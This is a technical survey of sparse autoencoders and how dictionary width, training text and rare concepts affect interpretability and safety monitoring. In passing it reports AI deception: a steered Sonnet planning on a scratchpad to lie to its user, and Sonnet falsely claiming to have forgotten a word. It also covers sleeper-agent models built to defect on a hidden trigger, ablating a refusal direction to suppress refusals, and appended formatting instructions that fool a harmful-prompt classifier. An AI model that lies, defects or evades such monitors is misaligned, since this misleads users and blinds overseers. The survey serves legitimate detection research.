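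New latents kept appearing in wider SAEs. Bussmann and Leask went through SAEs with 768 to 49,152 latents in order of size and kept each latent whose similarity to every latent already kept was below 0.7. They kept 40,214 of about 97,500 latents, or 41%. Half of the 97,500 came from the widest SAE, so the share of new latents seems to have stayed roughly steady as width grew. If tiling had taken over with α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, the share should have fallen from 43% to about 15%.

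This count probably overstates the number of new concepts. A latent that combines three perpendicular features equally has a similarity of only 0.58 with each, so it would count as new even if the narrower SAE had all three. Latents that tile a feature with many dimensions could also be far enough apart to count as new. Bussmann and Leask acknowledge that the 0.7 limit was somewhat arbitrary. Leask and colleagues later found the same two kinds of latent in Gemma Scope SAEs with about 16,000 and 32,000 latents, but the best limit for separating them there was 0.4. Chance differences between training runs have a smaller effect, since 94% of latents had a match above 0.7 in another GPT-2 SAE of the same size.

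To see how many latents in a wide SAE are combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the directions of the first one's latents. The second SAE reconstructed the 49,152 directions from 2,304 components, using about four per direction, and explained 55% of their variance. To test whether the components were meaningful, a language model was given descriptions of one latent's components and had to pick that latent's description out of five. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Much of what the wide SAE represents therefore seems to consist of parts that a far narrower SAE could represent, though the unexplained 45% of the variance may include concepts that only the wide one captures.

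The sparsity penalty also affects how many latents keep splitting. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) describes a small experiment in which the number of meaningful features had a known limit. The experiment trained SAEs on a network with 64 hidden neurons that solved three simple logical tasks, using dictionaries from half to 16 times the number of hidden neurons. With a penalty of at least 0.1, the number of features stopped growing as the dictionary widened, although a penalty of 10 suppressed features entirely. With a penalty of 0.01, the number kept growing because the SAEs split real features into spurious parts. A comparison across widths should therefore keep the penalty fixed, as Templeton and colleagues did.

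Extra width may not help with common concepts. Leask and colleagues trained single-latent classifiers on eight tasks, including identifying a text's language and telling whether an Amazon review was positive. Accuracy did not rise consistently with width, and the pattern varied by task. Even a narrow dictionary can have latents for concepts this common, and a wider one may split them. A researcher who needs both a rare concept and a common one may do better with two dictionaries of different widths than with the wider one alone.

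## What the relation predicts for rare and safety-relevant concepts

Anthropic's largest dictionary has a 50% chance of containing a latent for a concept that occurs about 85 times per billion tokens. Sonnet has learned many concepts that are far rarer. Some of the concepts missing from the dictionary are trivial, such as individual cafés, but others could matter to someone checking whether a model is safe.

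### Olah's dark-matter argument

In a July 2024 Anthropic note, Chris Olah tried to estimate how many features the dictionaries were missing. The largest dictionary had latents for some of San Francisco's neighbourhoods, but Claude could also answer questions about the city's small coffee shops and street intersections. Olah reasoned that each neighbourhood presumably has at least a hundred such businesses, streets and parks, so the model should have at least a hundred times as many features as the dictionary had found, and the missing ones should be correspondingly rarer. He made a similar argument about people, since Claude could say who he was but the dictionary was far from having a latent for him.

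Olah called these features the "dark matter" of interpretability because researchers can infer that they exist but cannot observe them. He thought they might be the vast majority of all features, and that researchers might never find the rarest ones without much more efficient methods. Templeton and colleagues expected that finding every feature in all of Sonnet's layers would take much more compute than it took to train Sonnet.

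By the frequency relation, increasing the number of features a hundredfold would require about 1.2 billion alive latents and lower the threshold to about 0.85 occurrences per billion tokens.

The weakest step in the argument is inferring that Sonnet has a feature for something because it knows about it. Sonnet could know about a café by combining several more general features, without having a feature for the café itself. A model can also know rare facts without representing them linearly, as OLMo seems to do with many stars and their constellations. The factor of a hundred is therefore better evidence about how many things Claude knows than about how many latents an ideal dictionary would need.

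### How much of the error comes from missing features

If a dictionary lacks latents for many features, those features should show up in its reconstruction error, **x** − x̂. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, examined this error in published SAEs for two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B. They collected about 247,000 activations, used 150,000 of them to fit a linear formula that predicts the error from the original activation **x**, and tested it on the rest. Depending on the SAE, it predicted 15% to 72% of the variance in the error.

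Missing features would make the SAE's error predictable from **x** with a linear formula. Suppose a dictionary has no latent for Croydon, and the model's Croydon direction is nearly perpendicular to the directions the dictionary has learned. The error then contains the part of **x** that lies along the Croydon direction, which a linear formula can extract. A linear formula is much worse at predicting errors that the SAE introduces, such as a latent firing when it should not, because the encoder is nonlinear.

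Engels and colleagues therefore split the error into a linear part, which the formula predicts, and a nonlinear remainder. In the middle layers, the linear part shrank as dictionaries widened, while the nonlinear part stayed roughly constant if the number of active latents was fixed. Extrapolating these trends, they expected some linear error to remain even in extremely wide dictionaries. They attributed this linear error to "dense" components of the activations, which a few latents cannot represent at any dictionary width.

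On this account, only the shrinking part of the linear error comes from features a wider dictionary could learn. Olah's rare features may account for that part but would not explain the rest.

The evidence that the linear and nonlinear parts differ in kind is suggestive. Engels and colleagues took an SAE with about 16,000 latents, for which the two parts were about equal in size, and trained a new SAE on each. The new SAEs explained 46% of the variance in the linear part and 41% in the nonlinear part. The latents from the linear part were also about 5 percentage points more interpretable. These differences are small, and the 41% shows that the nonlinear part has some structure an SAE can capture. In some other layers, the nonlinear part seemed to shrink as dictionaries widened.

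Even a precise breakdown of the error would not reveal how many features are missing, because rare features add little to it. Suppose that features are perpendicular and equally strong and that their frequencies follow Zipf's law. If a dictionary has latents for the N most common features and the model has 100N, the missing features' share of the activations' average squared length is

$$\frac{\sum_{i=N+1}^{100N} 1/i}{\sum_{i=1}^{100N} 1/i} \approx \frac{\ln 100}{\ln(100N) + 0.58}$$

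For N = 11.7 million, the missing features would be 99% of all features but only about 21% of what the SAE has to reconstruct. This share is sensitive to the rank-frequency exponent s. It would be about 8% with s = 1.1 and 42% with s = 0.9. Olah's claim about the number of missing features is therefore compatible with a wide range of reconstruction errors.

### Safety-related latents in Sonnet

Templeton and colleagues found latents for many themes related to AI safety. The table lists some of these latents and the dictionary each one came from.

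| Latent | Dictionary | Typical text on which it fires |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy or discreetness | 1M | Covert operations, anonymous donations |
| Sycophantic praise | 1M | Characters flattering an emperor or a master |
| Unsafe code | 1M | Code with security vulnerabilities |
| Treacherous turns | 34M | Companies and prosecutors going back on their word |
| Biding time or hiding strength | 34M | Characters waiting years for revenge |
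| Self-improving AI | 34M | Forum discussions of AI that improves itself |
| Scam emails | 34M | Requests for help with moving a fortune abroad |

Flattery, secrecy and betrayal are common in novels, films and forums, so it is unsurprising that these themes have latents. These latents fit the frequency relation but do not test it, because Templeton and colleagues did not count how often each theme occurs. The table shows that the published example of a latent for treacherous turns came from the 34M dictionary, but the 1M dictionary may also have one.

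These latents can respond to broader concepts than their names suggest. In AI safety, a treacherous turn usually means an AI system cooperating while it is weak, then turning on people once it is strong enough. The published examples for the "treacherous turns" latent are about people and companies. One describes a platform that convinces everyone of its good intentions, then brings in advertisements once it is dominant. The latent might fire on an AI's treacherous turn, but it would also fire on many ordinary betrayals.

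Latents for particular incidents or techniques are much less likely. The required dictionary grows quickly as concepts get rarer. Suppose, for example, that chess comes up 5,000 times per billion tokens and the Noah's Ark Trap, an opening trap in which Black's pawns surround a white bishop, comes up twice. In the table, a pN near 1 means an even chance that the dictionary has a latent for the concept.

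| Concept | pN in the 1M dictionary | pN in the 34M dictionary | Alive latents for an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 5.1 | 59 | 200,000 |
| Noah's Ark Trap | 0.002 | 0.02 | 500 million |

The largest dictionary almost certainly would not have a latent for the trap, though even the smallest would probably have one for chess. The largest might have latents for chess, traps and bishops, which together would narrow the subject down. But searching for the trap with the chess latent alone would turn up about 2,500 mentions of chess for every mention of the trap.

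Safety researchers face the same problem if they want to detect one specific behaviour, such as a model deliberately failing a test of its abilities, but have only a latent for deception in general. A technique newer than the SAE's training text is even harder to detect, because it never appears in that text.

### Concepts that are rare on the web but common in chat

A concept can be rare in the SAE's training text and still be central to how an assistant behaves. The training text for Sonnet's SAEs, for example, contained no "Human" and "Assistant" dialogues. An assistant's decision to refuse a request would hardly ever occur in that text, though it may occur thousands of times a day once the model is in use. By the frequency relation, the dictionary would probably lack a latent for that decision.

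More general latents can partly substitute for missing specific ones. The 1M-latent SAE was not trained on text in the "Human" and "Assistant" format, but several of its latents fired on a wide variety of prompts in that format. On ordinary text, the same latents responded to dialogue, interviews and chatbots. When Templeton and colleagues set one of them to minus two times its maximum, Sonnet dropped its assistant persona and answered questions in a more human-like way. But a latent for dialogue in general would not distinguish a conversation where the assistant is about to refuse from one where it is about to help.

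In *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) tested how much an SAE's training text matters for refusal. They trained two SAEs on activations from the middle of Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, a small open chat model. One used text from the Pile and the other used LmSys-Chat-1M, a collection of chatbot conversations. Each SAE had 32,768 latents and was trained on 400 million tokens. They formatted the Pile text as a user's instruction, so both datasets included the markers that separate turns in a chat.

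Earlier research had found that chat models have a "refusal direction". Kissane and colleagues computed it from 64 pairs of harmful and harmless instructions by subtracting the average activation for the harmless ones from the average for the harmful ones. They then tried to rebuild this direction from each SAE's latents, and needed more than 32 latents from the Pile SAE to do better than a single latent from the chat SAE.

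The chat SAE's most important latent for this task fired at the end of harmful requests, just before the model refused. The Pile SAE's nearest equivalent seemed to respond to any mention of harm, such as the word "bomb". Removing the chat latent's direction from the model's activations suppressed refusals on 100 harmful instructions slightly better than removing the refusal direction. Removing the Pile latent's direction worked less well.

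Kissane and colleagues attribute this to frequency, citing Templeton and colleagues. Text about harm is fairly common in the Pile, but harmful instructions are much rarer, so a small dictionary is unlikely to have a latent for them. A rough calculation makes this plausible. If Anthropic's relation applies to a dictionary with 32,768 alive latents, the threshold is about 30,500 occurrences per billion tokens. At 400 tokens per conversation, chat data would reach this threshold if one in 82 conversations contained a harmful request. Web text probably contains harmful instructions far less often.

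Anthropic's study left open whether an SAE's training text matters separately from the language model's. Both SAEs in this experiment read the same language model, and their training text still seems to matter a great deal. Kissane and colleagues also trained a pair of SAEs on the model as it was before chat training, and the one trained on chat data rebuilt the refusal direction better than the Pile SAE trained on the chat model itself. However, they trained only one SAE for each combination, did not count how often harmful requests occurred, and did not test whether a latent for refusal would appear in a Pile SAE with a wider dictionary.

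A test like this also depends on what counts as refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares directions for several kinds of refusal and non-compliance. It finds that the directions differ, but steering the model along any of them makes it refuse more in much the same way. A dictionary could have a good latent for one kind of refusal but a poor match for the direction that researchers chose.

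### Detecting harmful intent

Better training text did not fully solve the problem when Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to detect harmful requests in 2025. They compared SAE latents with linear probes, which are classifiers that use a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates. Both were used to detect harmful intent in user prompts to Gemma 2 9B, even when the prompt included a jailbreak, which is text designed to get around the model's safety training.

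They trained the classifiers on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 prompts from different sources, with jailbreaks that had not appeared in training. To make the task harder, they also disguised harmless requests as harmful ones. For example, a prompt might quote a dangerous request and ask only that it be repeated in capital letters.

| Classifier's input | Result |
|---|---|
| The model's activations | Nearly perfect, including on the new kinds of prompt |
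| One SAE latent | Could not fit even the training prompts |
| About 20 SAE latents | Good on prompts like the training ones, clearly worse on new kinds |
| The SAE's reconstruction of the activations | Significantly worse than the activations on new kinds of prompt |

The last row means the SAE lost some of the relevant information, rather than just spreading it over many latents. The SAE therefore only partly captured harmful intent, even in the weakest sense of "captured".

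Smith and colleagues suspected that the SAEs lacked chat-specific latents because their original training data contained no model-written responses. Fine-tuning the SAEs on chat data improved the results but closed only about half the gap to linear probes. Retraining them from scratch on chat data did about as well.

Two further attempts suggest that rarity was not the only problem. The researchers added the prompts from the detection task to the SAE's fine-tuning data, which should have made harmful intent more frequent. They also reset some of the latents at random before fine-tuning, in case the existing ones all represented other concepts. Neither change noticeably affected detection. This is only moderate evidence against the frequency explanation, because the fine-tuning was short and the results varied between runs.

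Harmful intent may also be hard to capture with a single latent. It can involve poisons, fraud or harassment, and the model may represent these separately. A linear probe would then succeed by combining them. Smith and colleagues mentioned this possibility but could not distinguish it from a failure of the SAE. They concluded that current SAEs were the wrong tool for this kind of task, and their team made basic research on SAEs a lower priority.

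Other comparisons gave similar results. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) found that linear probes outperformed SAE latents at recognising whether a question can be answered.

However, linear probes need labelled examples, and a researcher may have only a few. Templeton and colleagues built simple probes from the same small sets of examples that they had used to find latents. They could not interpret any of the probes' directions, and most of the directions failed to steer Sonnet as intended, even where the latents succeeded. The SAEs also helped the DeepMind team discover that their harmful and harmless prompts were formatted differently, which probes could have exploited. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* reports that simpler methods can find such flaws too.

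### What an auditor can infer from a latent

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model has a feature for some dangerous technique, searches a dictionary and finds no latent for it. How much this reveals depends on how likely the dictionary was to have such a latent in the first place. Let π be the probability, before the search, that the model has the feature, and let q be the probability that the dictionary has a latent for the feature if the model has it. If the search never misses a latent and the dictionary never has one for a feature that the model lacks, then after an unsuccessful search the probability that the model has the feature is

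$$\frac{\pi(1-q)}{\pi(1-q) + (1-\pi)}$$

With π = 50%, the results are as follows.

| Chance of a latent if the model has the feature | Probability that the model has it after a failed search |
|---|---|
| 95% | 5% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 2% | 49% |

A failed search is strong evidence if the concept is far above the threshold, but the auditor learns almost nothing from it if the concept is far below, because the search was almost bound to fail. An auditor should therefore estimate the concept's frequency in the SAE's training text before searching, and report the estimate with the result.

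A real search can miss a latent that exists, so a failed search is weaker evidence than the table suggests. One misleading method is to compute a direction for the concept, as with refusal, and run it through the SAE to see which latents fire. *Can Sparse Autoencoders Be Used to Decompose and Interpret Steering Vectors?* explains that such directions are unlike the activations the SAE was trained on. They can also point partly against a latent's direction, which an SAE cannot express because its latents never have negative strength. Kissane and colleagues avoided this by running the SAE on real activations and taking the difference afterwards.

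When a dictionary has no latent for a concept, a linear probe trained on the model's activations is a better test of whether the model represents it. In the DeepMind study, an auditor who relied on single latents could have concluded that Gemma did not represent harmful intent, although a probe detected it almost perfectly. A successful probe shows that the information is in the activations, but not that the model uses it.

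Finding a latent for a concept does not show how the model uses that concept. Templeton and colleagues warn that knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying are different things. When they asked Sonnet about itself, the latents that fired included ones for destructive AI and consciousness. This could be benign, since a model might use a latent for dangerous AI when explaining that it has been trained to be harmless.

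Steering gives some evidence about what a latent does. When the researchers set the secrecy latent to five times its maximum, Sonnet planned to lie to the user while reasoning on a scratchpad. This shows that the latent can produce deception, but its activation never gets that high without steering. Steering can also have effects that a latent's name does not suggest. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* reports that amplifying refusal latents made a model more resistant to jailbreaks but also worsened its performance on several benchmarks, even for safe inputs.

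An auditor can learn more by looking at which latents are active when a model misbehaves. In one test, Templeton and colleagues asked Sonnet to forget a word, and it replied that it had, although a model of this kind cannot do so. A latent for internal conflicts and dilemmas was active just before the answer. When they amplified this latent to twice its maximum, Sonnet revealed the word and admitted that it could not forget it. A search for latents about lying could easily have missed this one.

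### When rare features matter

Olah remarked that rare features are less important because they are uncommon, which is reasonable if the aim is to explain a model's typical behaviour. Under the assumptions of Mencattini and colleagues, missing a concept that occurs once per billion tokens adds only about a billionth to the expected reconstruction error.

A rare concept can still matter if a single occurrence does great harm. If a concept occurs a thousand times less often than another but does a million times as much harm each time, it contributes a thousand times as much expected harm. The SAE's loss doesn't measure harm, so training gives such a concept no priority. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* makes the related point that reconstruction loss may be a poor guide to performance on the tasks researchers care about.

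A rare concept also appears often in a heavily used service. At a trillion tokens a day, a concept that occurs once per billion tokens comes up about a thousand times daily.

A concept may also come up much more often in use than in the training text. Refusals are one example. Deliberate misuse is another, because someone who wants help with an obscure and dangerous technique will keep asking about it however rarely it appears on the web. They may also choose it because the model's developers are unlikely to be monitoring for it.

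## Getting a latent for a rare concept without a wider dictionary

If what matters is how often a concept appears in the SAE's own training text, a researcher can add text about a rare concept instead of adding latents. Suppose a topic makes up 0.1% of that text and the researcher raises it to 10%. A concept that occurs only within the topic becomes 100 times more frequent, so the relation predicts that capturing it takes a hundredth as many alive latents. For a concept that occurs once per billion tokens, the number needed would fall from about a billion to about 10 million, slightly fewer than Anthropic's largest dictionary has.

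### What oversampling can and cannot gain

Researchers call this oversampling. It helps less when the concept also occurs outside the topic. If half the mentions of a poison are in toxicology texts and half are in detective novels, raising toxicology's share of the training data from 0.1% to 10% makes the poison about 50 times more frequent instead of 100.

Concepts outside the topic become rarer as the topic takes up more of the text. If the topic fills 10% of the text, other concepts lose only a tenth of their frequency, which hardly matters. If it fills 90%, they become ten times rarer, and any whose frequency was less than ten times the threshold fall below it.

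The topic's other rare concepts also become more frequent, and they compete for the same latents. In the simplest allocation model, this doesn't necessarily raise the frequency threshold for getting a latent. If frequencies follow Zipf's law and the topic accounts for 0.1% of features, about as many topic features rise above the threshold as other features fall below it. Roughly a tenth of the dictionary would then go to the topic.

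Finding the extra text may be the hardest part. A run on 10 billion tokens would need a billion tokens about the topic, and if the topic makes up 0.1% of natural text, the researcher would have to search a trillion tokens to find them. Repeating a smaller collection raises the token count without adding variety, so the SAE may learn latents for particular documents. The researcher could instead have a language model write the text.

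### Anthropic's bioweapons experiment

Anthropic tried this in September 2024 and described the result in a short post, asking readers to treat it like preliminary findings shared at a lab meeting. The researchers wanted latents specific to biological weapons but found few, even in Sonnet's 34M dictionary. The most relevant latents responded to resources for making dangerous or illegal things in general, including bombs and recreational drugs.

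The researchers then added synthetic text about bioweapons to the SAE's training mix. In the new dictionary, the latent that best predicted harmful biological prompts responded to text about modifying pathogens. Another important latent responded to text about dispersing viral particles.

The change is in the direction the relation predicts, but the experiment did not measure how large the change was. The post does not give the retrained dictionary's width, the share of synthetic text or the frequency of any concept. Without these, readers cannot tell whether the frequency curve shifted as predicted, or whether making a concept 100 times more frequent works as well as making the dictionary 100 times wider.

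The comparison does help show whose training text matters. Sonnet was the language model both times, so its training text cannot explain the difference. The most likely cause is the SAE's training text, though a different random start or a different width could have contributed. Sonnet's training text may still matter, since an SAE cannot learn a latent for a concept the model does not represent.

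A direct test would be to train three SAEs of the same width on text mixtures in which a topic makes up 0.1%, 1% and 10% of the text, respectively, then check each SAE for latents for a hundred of the topic's concepts. If only the SAE's training text matters, plotting the share of concepts with latents against their frequency in that text should give the same curve for all three SAEs. If only the model's training text matters, the same concepts should have latents in all three SAEs, apart from chance differences between runs.

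In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues tested whether oversampling biology text in an SAE's training data helps classifiers detect harmful biological prompts. They trained the classifiers on the SAE's latent activations, using synthetic prompts. Oversampling improved the classifiers on every test set except the one named "human". The other test sets were all synthetic, so part of the gain may have come from the added text resembling the test prompts.

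Synthetic text can also contain misleading patterns. One latent fired on instructions about academic formatting, such as word counts and italics. It was active in 10–15% of the prompts in three synthetic sets, and most of those prompts were harmless, so the classifier learned to treat formatting instructions as a sign of harmlessness. When the researchers added such instructions to the end of 300 harmful prompts, the classifier labeled almost all of them harmless.

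Training a classifier directly on Sonnet-style activations, without an SAE, would not avoid this problem. The researchers' classifier on raw activations failed in the same way, because the fault was in the data. Adding synthetic text to an SAE's training mix will probably still produce some latents that represent the text's format.

### Specialized SAEs

Real text about the topic avoids the quirks of synthetic text, if a researcher can find enough of it. Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024), in *Decoding Dark Matter*, describe a way to find such text from a few examples. They call an SAE trained on it a Specialized SAE, and they applied the method to physics.

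1. They took a seed of 9,200 tokens from physics papers.
2. They searched OpenWebText, a large collection of web pages, for text related to the seed, and kept 13.9 million tokens.
3. They took an existing general SAE with 16,384 latents, trained on Google's small Gemma 2B model, and trained it for 1,000 more steps on the retrieved text.
4. In some runs, they also changed the loss so that badly reconstructed cases counted for more.

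The experiments took less than 12 hours on four graphics processors. To judge each SAE, the researchers replaced Gemma's activations with the SAE's reconstruction and measured how well Gemma still predicted text.

Training text found by searching for shared words helped on physics papers but did poorly on physics questions written as instructions. Text found by searching for similar meaning, using an embedding model, gave better results on both. Training repeatedly on the seed itself improved results on papers but worsened them on the instructions, which suggests that the SAE was learning the format of papers as well as their content.

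The altered loss in step 4 is called a tilted loss. For a batch of B tokens with losses ℒᵢ, it is

$$\tilde{\mathcal{L}}(t) = \frac{1}{t}\log\left(\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} e^{t\mathcal{L}_i}\right)$$

When t is close to zero, the tilted loss is close to the ordinary average. As t grows, it approaches the largest loss in the batch. In a batch of nine red tokens and one blue token from the colour example, with no blue latent in the dictionary, each red token has a loss of 0.19 and the blue token has a loss of 1. The average is 0.27, and the blue token has a tenth of the influence on training. With t = 10, the tilted loss is 0.77 and the blue token has 99.7% of the influence.

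Tilting cannot replace the search for relevant text, because it only reweights tokens that are already in the batch. At 4,096 tokens per batch, a concept that occurs once per billion tokens would appear in about one batch in 244,000. The worst-reconstructed token in a batch could also come from garbled text rather than from an example of a rare concept.

In a small experiment on children's stories, tilting lowered the largest errors on rare tokens but slightly raised the average error. On physics text, it produced latents that fired more broadly. Muhamed and colleagues see this as a tradeoff because the latents detect more cases but give less precise control over the model. Broader latents could also be less likely to pass Anthropic's description test.

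The best evidence that Specialized SAEs cover rarer concepts comes from individual tokens. For each latent, the researchers found the ten output tokens that its direction most promotes. They then measured what share of the tokens in physics papers appeared on at least one of these lists. The Specialized SAE covered many more of the rare tokens than an SAE given extra training on general web text, and tilting increased this coverage further. But a latent that promotes the token "boson" doesn't necessarily fire on text about bosons, and the experiment didn't show how much wider a general SAE would have to be to match this coverage.

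Other changes to training may help rare features too. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) reports that one method had an average F1 of 0.95 on the rarest quarter of features in SynthSAEBench, the artificial test data with known features. The dictionary had 16,384 latents, as many as there were true features. A competing method left only two latents dead but recovered the features less accurately, so keeping latents alive is not enough for accurate recovery. Better training may help less in real dictionaries, which probably lack room for every feature.

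### The 12.5% gain

The most quoted result for Specialized SAEs comes from a test on short biographies. Muhamed and colleagues trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses, using the activations of Pythia-70M, a very small language model. In the training data, every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman, so the classifier could succeed by recognising gender. They then tried to make it ignore gender by finding and switching off the SAE latents that carried gender information.

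They tested the result on equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. Worst-group accuracy, the classifier's lowest accuracy on any of these four groups, was 24.4% before they switched off any latents.

To make the Specialized SAEs, the researchers used five biographies as the seed to retrieve 8 million tokens from the Pile. They also repeated the test with only the first 4,096 latents of each SAE, to imitate a dictionary that lacks many relevant latents.

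| SAE | Worst-group accuracy | After retraining the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| General, 32,768 latents | 76.0% | 89.0% |
| Specialized, 32,768 latents | 88.5% | 89.5% |
| General, cut to 4,096 latents | 48.6% | 57.1% |
| Specialized, cut to 4,096 latents | 78.8% | 88.5% |

The gain of 12.5 percentage points is the difference between the first two rows before retraining. Retraining the classifier with the gender latents still switched off reduced the difference to half a point. The gain remained after retraining only in the smaller dictionaries, which fits the idea that specialising helps most when latents are missing. Even there, the comparison favours the Specialized SAE, because cutting away seven-eighths of a dictionary damages it, and any further training, even on general text, might repair some of the damage.

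This test also provides little evidence about rare concepts, because gender is not rare. Sam Marks, who helped develop the latent-removal method, noted in an online discussion that deleting gendered words from the biographies works well too. He concluded that the task was easier than he had expected.

### Training on one domain only

A researcher who cares about a single field can train an SAE only on text from that field. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, trained SAEs on activations of Google's Gemma 2 models from about 195,000 medical questions and answers, or 50 million tokens. These SAEs explained 15–20% more variance than comparable Gemma Scope SAEs. A linear formula also predicted less of their remaining error, which suggests they missed fewer features.

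The medical SAEs had latents for infectious mononucleosis, hair cells in the ear and the use of the enzyme catalase to tell bacteria apart. The example latents from a Gemma Scope SAE with about 32,000 latents were much more general, such as those for the word "often" and the articles "a" and "an". The researchers selected these examples, so the lists do not show how many medical concepts each SAE captured.

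The mononucleosis latent had a perfect F1 score, but this score measures how well the latent's description predicts where it fires. It does not show that the latent fires on every mention of the disease.

O'Neill and colleagues conclude that a domain-specific SAE of reasonable size can learn all the features its domain requires, but their error measurements can't establish this because rare features add very little to the error. Their widest dictionary had about a million latents and trained on only 47 tokens per latent, compared with about 2,500 for OpenAI's largest. A concept with a frequency of 1/N, where N is the number of latents, would have appeared about 47 times in its training text.

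Someone could test the frequency relation on their published medical text by counting how often each of a few hundred diseases occurs and checking which ones have latents. In a dictionary with 65,536 alive latents, a concept that occurs about 760 times in 50 million tokens should have an even chance of having a latent.

### Fitting a small SAE to another SAE's errors

Training on a new domain can damage a dictionary's existing latents. *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting* avoids this by leaving the general SAE unchanged and training a second, smaller SAE to predict its error. Both SAEs take the original activation as input, and the final reconstruction is the sum of their outputs. The smaller SAE has no constant term, so its output is zero when none of its latents fire.

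Because the general SAE already reconstructs common features, the new latents are less likely to duplicate them. The researchers used 1,024 new latents, with about five active per token, and trained them on a billion tokens from each domain. They compared this with other ways of adapting a general SAE for Qwen 2.5 7B, an open model. The table shows how much variance each method explained on United Nations debates and on general web text.

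| Method | UN debates | General text |
|---|---|---|
| General SAE, unchanged | 69.3% | 71.9% |
| Small SAE fitted to the errors | 77.4% | 71.9% |
| 1,024 new latents added to the general SAE, starting from random weights | 77.4% | 71.6% |
| 1,024 latents copied from a fine-tuned SAE | 70.3% | 71.9% |
| Whole SAE fine-tuned on the debates | 85.0% | 51.5% |

Fine-tuning the whole SAE gave the best result on the debates but made it much worse on general text. Fitting a small SAE to the errors preserved performance on general text, but was only slightly better than adding new latents. On chemistry and Russian texts, adding latents explained slightly more of the variance but used more active latents per token.

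With fewer than 100 million tokens of training text, the small SAE could reduce the variance explained on general text by up to 31%. This loss became negligible beyond about 200 million tokens. A researcher therefore has to monitor performance on general text during training, because the combined SAE can get worse there even while its results on the target domain look good.

Some of the new latents seem to capture missing concepts. One responded to oxygen in chemical contexts, while the three most similar latents in the general SAE responded to numerical thresholds, people's names and phrases about risk. But an SAE's error can contain traces of concepts the SAE has already captured. In the bioweapons study, Bricken and colleagues found that a classifier could detect harmful prompts about as well from the error alone as from the latents. They suggested that the sparsity penalty makes latents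 fire more weakly, which leaves part of each feature in the error. A small SAE fitted to the errors could use some of its latents to represent these leftovers.

Anthropic's threshold does not apply directly to such a small SAE. With 1,024 latents, 1/N is about one in a thousand tokens, but the new latents do not have to represent the most common features, which the general SAE already covers. They could therefore capture rarer concepts than 1/N suggests. The researchers measured explained variance and did not count concepts, so how much rarer is unknown.

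### When the concept is already known

Oversampling a specific concept requires examples of it, and a researcher with enough examples could use them to train a linear probe instead. If an SAE the size of Anthropic's largest were trained on 10 billion tokens, a concept would need about 850 mentions in that text to reach the threshold. Those mentions would already be a useful set of examples for a probe, which takes almost no compute to train compared with an SAE.

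Probes can sometimes be trained without examples of the behaviour they detect. Anthropic's *probes catch sleeper agents* concerns models that Anthropic had deliberately trained to behave well until a hidden trigger made them "defect" and pursue a harmful goal. The researchers made probes from generic pairs of exchanges in which the model answers yes or no when asked whether it is doing something dangerous, with no information about the trigger or the harmful behaviour. The probes still scored above 99% at telling when the models would defect, where 50% is chance. Behaviour that arises without deliberate training might be harder to detect.

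The case for using probes on known concepts is part of a broader argument in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* that SAEs are more useful for discovering unknown concepts than for acting on known ones. Its evidence includes an evaluation on 113 classification tasks, in which SAE-based classifiers did not beat classifiers trained directly on activations, and another on 500 concepts, in which four simpler methods beat the SAE. One explanation is that the SAE's latents cannot contain more information about the text than the activations they are computed from.

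When the goal is discovery, researchers cannot label examples in advance, because nobody has thought of the concepts yet. One project described in the paper used an SAE to find out what makes readers click on news headlines. The team selected the latents that best predicted clicks and had a language model describe them. Researchers can then label headlines for each suggested concept and test whether it predicts clicks, without using the SAE. A latent that misses many cases does less harm here than in a monitor, because researchers can catch the mistake with this test.

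By this argument, oversampling makes most sense when a researcher knows the topic but not which concepts within it matter. In Anthropic's experiment, for example, the researchers chose bioweapons as the topic, and the SAE produced separate latents for modifying pathogens and dispersing viruses. Someone who wanted only a detector for pathogen modification could have trained a probe instead.

Classifiers built on latents sometimes beat probes even when the concept is known. Bricken and colleagues tested both on harmful and harmless prompts translated into other languages or encoded in formats such as base64. With a dictionary trained on 90% biology text, the latent-based classifier scored 0.96, where 0.5 is chance, and a probe scored 0.90. In their Sonnet experiment, however, probes did slightly better on the "human" prompts. Probes also did better in the DeepMind study of harmful intent, even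 on new kinds of prompt.

Marks argues that SAEs could be valuable for a known concept when no available data isolates it. In the biography test, gender and profession matched perfectly in the training data, so a probe trained on those labels could not separate them. A person can pick out the gender latents by reading descriptions of the latents. Another researcher in the discussion doubted that this problem would arise often, since the effort spent on interpretability could go into collecting better data.

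### Choosing a method

The choice depends on how specific the target is, how much relevant text and labelled data are available, and whether training an SAE is feasible. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) compares probes and SAEs under limits like these. It also considers adding a prompt about the task before reading the model's activations, which the researchers expected to help most when labels are scarce. The prompt adds computation every time the monitor runs.

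With any SAE method, it helps to prepare two lists of concepts before training, one from the target topic and one from ordinary text. Testing both lists before and after training shows what the SAE loses in gaining the new latents. The test passages for the topic list need to come from a source not used in the training text, because otherwise a latent for the source's format could be mistaken for a latent for the concept.

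| Method | What it requires | Main cost | What it can distort | How failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oversampling | A known topic and a large supply of text about it | Training an SAE again | Concepts outside the topic lose latents, and synthetic text adds latents for its format | New latents respond to the added text but miss the concept in other sources |
| Specialized SAE | A general SAE, a few seed examples and a corpus to search | Searching the corpus and a short period of training | The seed's biases carry over, and tilting makes latents broader | Good results on text like the seed, poor results in other formats |
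| SAE trained on one domain | Enough varied text from the domain | Training an SAE from the start | Little room for concepts from other fields | High error on ordinary text, or rare domain concepts still without latents |
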